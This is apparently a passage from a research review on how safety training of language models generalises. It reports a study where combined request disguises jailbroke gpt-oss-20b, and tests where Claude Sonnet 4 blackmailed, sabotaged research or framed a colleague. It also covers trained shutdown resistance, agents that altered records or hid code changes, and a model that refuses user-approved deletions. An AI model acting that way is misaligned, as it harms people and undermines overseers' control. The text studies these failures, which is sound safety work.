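A more direct test of generalisation is to try attacks that differ from those in training. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, combined known ways of disguising a harmful request and used them on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. One technique alone succeeded 14.3% of the time, and the combination succeeded 71.4% of the time.

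The study used 70 of its own prompts, ten for each of seven kinds of harm, but the reported rates correspond to exactly one and five of the seven categories, so the evidence is weaker than 70 prompts would suggest. Adding the third technique to the best pair made no difference.

The study shows that this model's refusals didn't cover some combinations of familiar attacks. It can't confirm its title's implication that reinforcement learning caused these failures, because it doesn't compare models that differ only in their training. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss-20b to rank instructions by their source and to reason about safety rules. Shida and colleagues think the combined prompts overload the model's reasoning, but several disguises may instead make the harm harder to recognise. The study offers no evidence about the unit of reward.

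### Training on reasons as well as behaviour

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) points out that a single preference label can fit several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. For example, a rater may choose a refusal over a harmful answer out of concern for the people at risk, but the label would fit a preference for apologies equally well.

Kutasov and colleagues compared training on approved behaviour with training on the same behaviour plus an explanation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a colleague for a crime, and it did such things 22% of the time. They then trained it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant refrained from such behaviour in similar situations, but the rate fell only to 15%.

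For the next version, the researchers told the model that generated the transcripts to think about ethics and openness, then deleted this instruction before training. The assistant in the transcripts still resisted, but now it usually explained why. Training on these transcripts cut the rate to about 3%, and the results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts. The 3% comes from the best of several instructions, so it slightly overstates the improvement, but hardly by enough to explain the gap.

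A dataset that looked much less like the test worked better still. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Training on three million tokens of this advice matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of the imitation scenarios. The model also did better in a broader automated audit, whereas the imitation scenarios had improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in held-out audits. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its principles, the rate was 19%.

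In a much simpler experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-4B to put the final answers to maths problems in a box. They then asked it questions about other subjects. The table shows how often it used a box.

| Training examples | Boxed answers outside maths (%) |
|---|---|
| Boxed answers only | 10.3 |
| With the sentence "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5 |
| Same sentence, no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4 |
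| With a neutral sentence that doesn't mention boxes | 62.5 |

The third row is relevant to credit assignment because the model learned to box its answers everywhere even though training put no direct pressure on those tokens. Once the model has written that it always uses a box, it tends to use one, much as it would continue an opening supplied to it. A stated reason may therefore work partly as a prefix that the model generates for itself.

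De la Fuente and Conmy say they have no explanation for the result in the fourth row. Other neutral sentences gave between 21.5% and 62.5%. Without the comparison with neutral sentences, the entire gain would seem to come from the content of the reason. They also found that more explicit reasoning strengthened a trained tendency to resist shutdown, so explanations can spread bad behaviour as well as good.

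Teaching a model the reasons for refusing also has limits. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) reports that training a model to reason from safety guidelines made it more resistant to unfamiliar attacks, but it did worse than the best existing methods on some of them. After blackmail rates had fallen, Anthropic found other failures in new simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records or hid a code change.

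### Checking for the intended reason

A model may explain its behaviour well but act for other reasons. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), the researchers ask a model about its preferences, then ask a follow-up question about its answer. A judge sorts the reason the model gives into categories, such as "my constitution says so" or a benefit to American jobs and industry. The judge is told not to guess at hidden reasoning, so the method measures only what the model says about itself.

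Changing one fact at a time tests the behaviour more directly. In the full-disk example, the backups could belong to a colleague in one version of the task and to the user, who has approved their deletion, in another. A model that has learned to protect other people's data should ask before deleting the colleague's backups but delete the user's. A model that has learned to avoid deletion will refuse in both cases, and one that has learned only to refuse dangerous-sounding requests will delete the backups in both. The wording and position of the changed fact should also vary, or the model could pass by reacting to a phrase such as "a colleague's".

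### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment seems to change only the unit of reward and then measure whether the model recovers late in a response, and whether its safe behaviour survives further training and generalises. A few come close. *SafeSteer* (2026) varied how much of each response it used to choose which tokens to train on. Using a single token selected only refusal words such as "Sorry", while using longer stretches also selected words related to the harm itself. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) gave extra weight to important refusal tokens and reports better resistance to jailbreaks. Both papers change which tokens safety training emphasises, rather than how much text one reward covers, while Kutasov and colleagues changed the content of the examples.

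The missing experiment would train two groups of models from the same starting model and the same set of judgements, in which a checker marks the harmful or false segments of every response. One group would receive a separate penalty for each marked segment, and the other would receive the sum of those penalties as a single score for the response. Both groups would use the same prompts, starting contexts, KL penalty and number of sampled tokens.

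If training assigns each token the penalties for its own segment and all later ones, the expected update for a given model is the same in both groups. Any difference between the groups then comes from noise and its effects over many steps. A third group, in which each token receives only the penalty for its own segment, would show the effect of also changing the objective. Half the models in each group should also be trained to continue responses that open harmfully, since late recovery may otherwise be too rare to measure.

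The researchers would then test each finished model on supplied openings of several lengths and on agent tasks with one fact changed. They would also fine-tune it for a fixed number of steps on harmful data and on ordinary tasks. They would have to compare models that were equally safe before this fine-tuning as well as models with equal training, because a model that starts out safer may simply take longer to fail. They would also need several training runs and large tests. Reliably telling a 10% failure rate from a 15% one takes about 700 independent cases per group.
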